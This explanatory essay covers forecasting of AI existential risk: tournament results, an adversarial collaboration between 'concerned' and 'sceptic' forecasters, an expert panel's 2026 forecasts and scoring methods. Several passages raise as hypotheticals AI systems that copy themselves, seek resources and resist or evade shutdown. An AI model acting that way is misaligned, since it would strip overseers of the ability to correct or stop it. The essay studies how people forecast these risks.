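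### Why four months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of debate, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

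That evidence fits other explanations too. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, even if they have weighed the evidence perfectly.

Participants also described practical obstacles. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions when a few central disagreements mattered most. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details.

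The experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common.

### Does accuracy on near-term questions show who is right?

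The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations, none statistically significant, between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views about 2100. If the best short-term forecasters had agreed about 2100, we would have a reason to trust their view, but these correlations don't provide one.

This is only weak evidence that there is no link between skill and views on risk. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, the answers to those were closely related, and superforecasters and experts differed little in accuracy, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

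Superforecasters' past record is a weak reason to prefer their lower estimates, because they earned it mostly on questions that lasted under a year and had reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Nobody has measured whether they can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. In the tournament, they were no more accurate than the experts. Alexander found that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, and disagreed most about things that had never happened.

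Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong to be calm about AI risk, because their calm seems to have depended more on other beliefs than on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the 3% that AI experts gave without that assumption.

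The misses on AI progress therefore justify raising the superforecasters' estimate, but not replacing it with the experts'. They are also a reason to doubt any very low estimate from people who have recently been surprised. Someone who can't tell which group is right and weights them equally gets a risk of about 1.7%. Giving the superforecasters nine times as much weight as the experts still results in 0.64%, because the experts' higher estimate pulls the average up.

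### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

The institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "concerned" researchers and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

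The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so these figures show the gap between two opposing groups rather than what experts or superforecasters generally think.

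Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. The concerned group replied that base rates are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, that AI systems might seek resources and resist shutdown in pursuit of many different goals, and that nobody knew how to prevent this.

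Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for near-term questions. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, a participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated the risk implied by a "no" and how much the participant should expect to learn from the answer.

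For example, suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her risk estimate to 28% if it did. If it did not, she would have to lower her estimate to 15.7%, so that the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%. Her expected log score on the question about 2100 is 0.500 now and 0.490 once she learns the answer to the 2030 question (lower is better). Knowing the outcome in 2100 would bring the score to zero, so the 2030 answer provides about 2% of what she could learn. The concerned group's best questions provide a similar share.

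The table shows median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the two risks in each row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
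| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most useful question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The METR question did most to bring the groups together, but it would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a typical pair's 22.7-point gap. Most of that would come from a "no", which would slightly lower the concerned group's estimate. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but they thought that answer very unlikely. This partly follows from arithmetic, since someone who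 puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in most economically important mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being.

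### Which of the questions have answers

Most of the deadlines fall in 2030, so few of the questions have been answered. The clearest answer is on mathematics, where AI has solved novel problems on any ordinary reading of the phrase. The sceptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the result slightly favours the sceptics' judgement of AI progress. But it should barely affect anyone's estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if the answer was yes than if it was no, and the median sceptic expected the answer not to change their estimate.

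AI has also become much better at programming. The groups gave similar probabilities, 65% and 70%, on the question about it, so a "yes" would do little to show which group forecast better.

The questions that would matter more, about METR's findings and whether researchers and superforecasters change their minds, run until 2030. So the questions settled by progress since 2023 are mostly ones that participants had already judged to be weak evidence about risk.

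### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast risks from AI in its ninth survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for events of very different sizes, some of which could resolve within a few years.

One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. In 2022, by contrast, experts had been more worried than superforecasters about extinction. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

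If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of 4% a year would give close to the same figure for 2035, so the forecast doesn't imply that the danger will grow quickly as AI improves.

Panellists also estimated, for two scenarios, the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. By 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the "slow" progress scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the "rapid" one.

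| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The median forecast depends heavily on whom the organisers invite, so the difference probably doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's experts included many people who already worried about such risks.

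The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute is monitoring whether government action over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 meets the question's conditions.

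The forecasts of cybercrime losses will be among the first that can be scored. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively. Accurate forecasts would show that the experts understand something about how AI spreads through crime, but they would be weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

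### What conditional forecasts can and cannot show

Conditional forecasts show which developments would worry people. For example, the panel put the risk five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. This doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways.

The adversarial collaboration had the same problem. Suppose the US government passes strict AI rules. The rules might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that something alarming had happened. A forecaster could therefore raise her estimate of the risk after hearing the news and still think the rules were a good idea. Most participants seemed to answer this way, taking into account everything they could infer from the event.

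People may also imagine different events when they read the same words. If a survey asks what they would think if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried person may picture a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. They would then seem to disagree about how to react, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

Someone must decide which scenario happened before the panel's conditional forecasts can be scored. A world with less progress than the "slow" scenario may not fit any of the scenarios. In a comment on a 2025 critique of the panel, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that the slow scenario for 2030 included robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought that much progress very unlikely.

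### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Forecasters can get quick feedback on a distant question if researchers compare their answers with those of other forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a way to do this, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Researchers recruit people with excellent forecasting records, randomly assign them to separate teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can then score a forecast about 2050 within days.

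Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecasts. In theory, the best way to predict what careful people on the other team will say is to work out the right answer, provided the teams cannot use easier strategies, such as agreeing on a number or giving an obvious round figure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier evidence that accuracy on reciprocal scoring and accuracy on real outcomes are highly correlated, at least in the short run.

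The method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. If everyone thinks the risk of extinction is 0.4%, everyone gets a perfect score, whether the true risk is 0.04% or 4%. This is a serious weakness for AI, where forecasters have often erred in the same direction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores as imperfect proxies and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real events.

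In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better judges may be less worried, but less worried participants may also have had an advantage in predicting others' views. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is close to the group's median can predict it well without knowing more about AI, and most participants gave low estimates of extinction.

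### Asking what a later panel will say

Another substitute is to have forecasters predict how a panel will judge events once they have happened. On the expert panel's question about rapid AI progress, the average forecast was that 23% of panellists would judge that it had occurred, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% probability. Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why the predicted share differs from a probability.

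An expert might think rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 13 to choose it by mistake. Under squared-error scoring, which the survey used, her best answer is the average of the two numbers weighted by their probabilities, about 21 panellists or 37%. With the same belief about AI progress, her best answer under absolute-error scoring would be the more likely number, 13 panellists or 23%.

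The error also affected how people answered. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one respondent, David Mathers, said he had misread it. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the panellists thought they were answering.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the method by arguing that a question about the panel's later verdict can be scored. The method also separates one stubborn expert's opinion from the judgement of the group, which the institute trusts more. But we can't tell from a 50% answer alone whether the forecaster expects the panel to be right about an uncertain future or to answer at random whatever happens.

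The institute corrected the wording of its report. Karger said the error had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the survey. However, the correction can't establish what the respondents meant. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and separately for what the panel will say, so that researchers can score the second answer without mistaking it for the first.
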